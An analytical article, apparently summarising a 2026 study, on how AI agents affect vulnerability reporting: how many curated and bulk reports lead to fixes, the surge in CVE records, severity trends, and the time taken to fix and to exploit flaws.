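Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of curated reports, but 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. Google's Big Sleep has the highest rate, and fixes by outside maintainers are good evidence that most of its reports were worth sending. The 87 reports on its public tracker don't show how many other findings the agent produced or whether Google discarded any. Patch the Planet led to about six times as many fixes as Big Sleep despite its lower fix rate, but it also left maintainers with 1,612 reports that had not led to a fix, compared with five from Big Sleep.

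Low fix rates predate AI agents. The syzbot system, which automatically fuzzes the Linux kernel, had a fix rate of 26% between 2019 and 2023. Project Zero, Google's team of human researchers, had about the same fix rate as the AI agent Big Sleep. How a bug-finding program operates may therefore matter more than whether a person or an agent found the flaw.

Lbath and colleagues warn against assuming that the way reports are sent causes the difference, because the programs also differ in their targets and in how valid, severe and old their reports are. Only fixes made within 90 days count for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, while other programs had longer. The study also counts Patch the Planet's and Anthropic's reports as bulk, although engineers reviewed the former and outside firms reviewed many of the latter, so human review alone doesn't make a report "curated".

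curl's 45 reports from the OSS Scanner are a useful exception. They arrived all at once, yet within a month the maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems. Counting only those 30, about two thirds of the reports had led to action. curl had asked for the scan and has people who work on the code full time. Other projects may get to far fewer of the reports they receive, even if the reports are equally good.

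### Can agents take credit for the surge in CVE records?

From January to October 2026, organizations published 89,749 CVE records, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The number of records rose in every class of vulnerability. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

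Only 2,290 of the 2026 records, between 2.4% and 2.8% in each quarter, name an AI system as the finder. Even if nobody would have found any of these flaws without AI, they would account for less than 5% of the increase. AI's true contribution is probably much larger, because most records don't name a tool. At curl, AI had some part in every recent report.

The share that names an AI system stayed almost constant while the total nearly quadrupled. If agents caused most of the growth during the year, finders must have become less likely to name them. That is possible, since many of the finders are new. In 2026, 70% of credits went to people or groups who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. One newcomer was Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how Otto spent six hours using two free models to find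 a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. The flaw received a CVE number. This case shows that AI can lead to a new record without much expertise, though not how often beginners fail.

More of the rise may come from software owners using AI on their own code than from outside finders. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for third-party issuers. But the totals also depend on issuers' habits, since an organization that numbers more minor flaws will publish more records even if its software hasn't become less secure. Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity flaws to save work, but concluded that if curl refused to number a real vulnerability, someone else would.

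The share of flaws rated high or critical in the records also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Lbath and colleagues still find the rise when they compare the same issuers and types of flaw. Records that name an AI system had about the same share as other records from their issuers, so there is no sign that agents find unusually severe flaws. Maintainers may disagree with the public ratings. curl doesn't publish scores on the usual scale, so others supply them, and a flaw that its maintainers consider minor could count as severe in these totals.

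Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. This is consistent with agents finding flaws that people had missed, but most of the increase reflected the overall rise in records. Lbath and colleagues could determine the age of most kernel flaws but only 2 to 3% of the others.

### Time to fix and time to attack

The surge has not clearly slowed repairs. Among 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond, the yearly median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixes. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the figures can show whether the surge has delayed fixes for other reports, but not how quickly vendors fix agents' findings. They also exclude unfixed reports, so a growing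 backlog might not affect the median.

Chrome's records show that in 2026 it took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, but 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system. This may be because AI-assisted reports include better evidence or suggested patches, or because they describe flaws that are easier to fix.

The time to attack hasn't clearly changed either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among those added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay has been two to five days every year since 2022. The number of attacks could still have risen, because twice as many attacks with the same delays would have the same median. Mandiant reports a large fall in the time from patch to first attack, but most of it happened by 2023, before agents were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

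Agents can now work much faster than that. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browser engines within hours. Criminals have also used agents in real attacks, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them. Their 2026 figures for attacks cover only flaws published by mid-July, before the monthly number of new CVE records reached its October peak.
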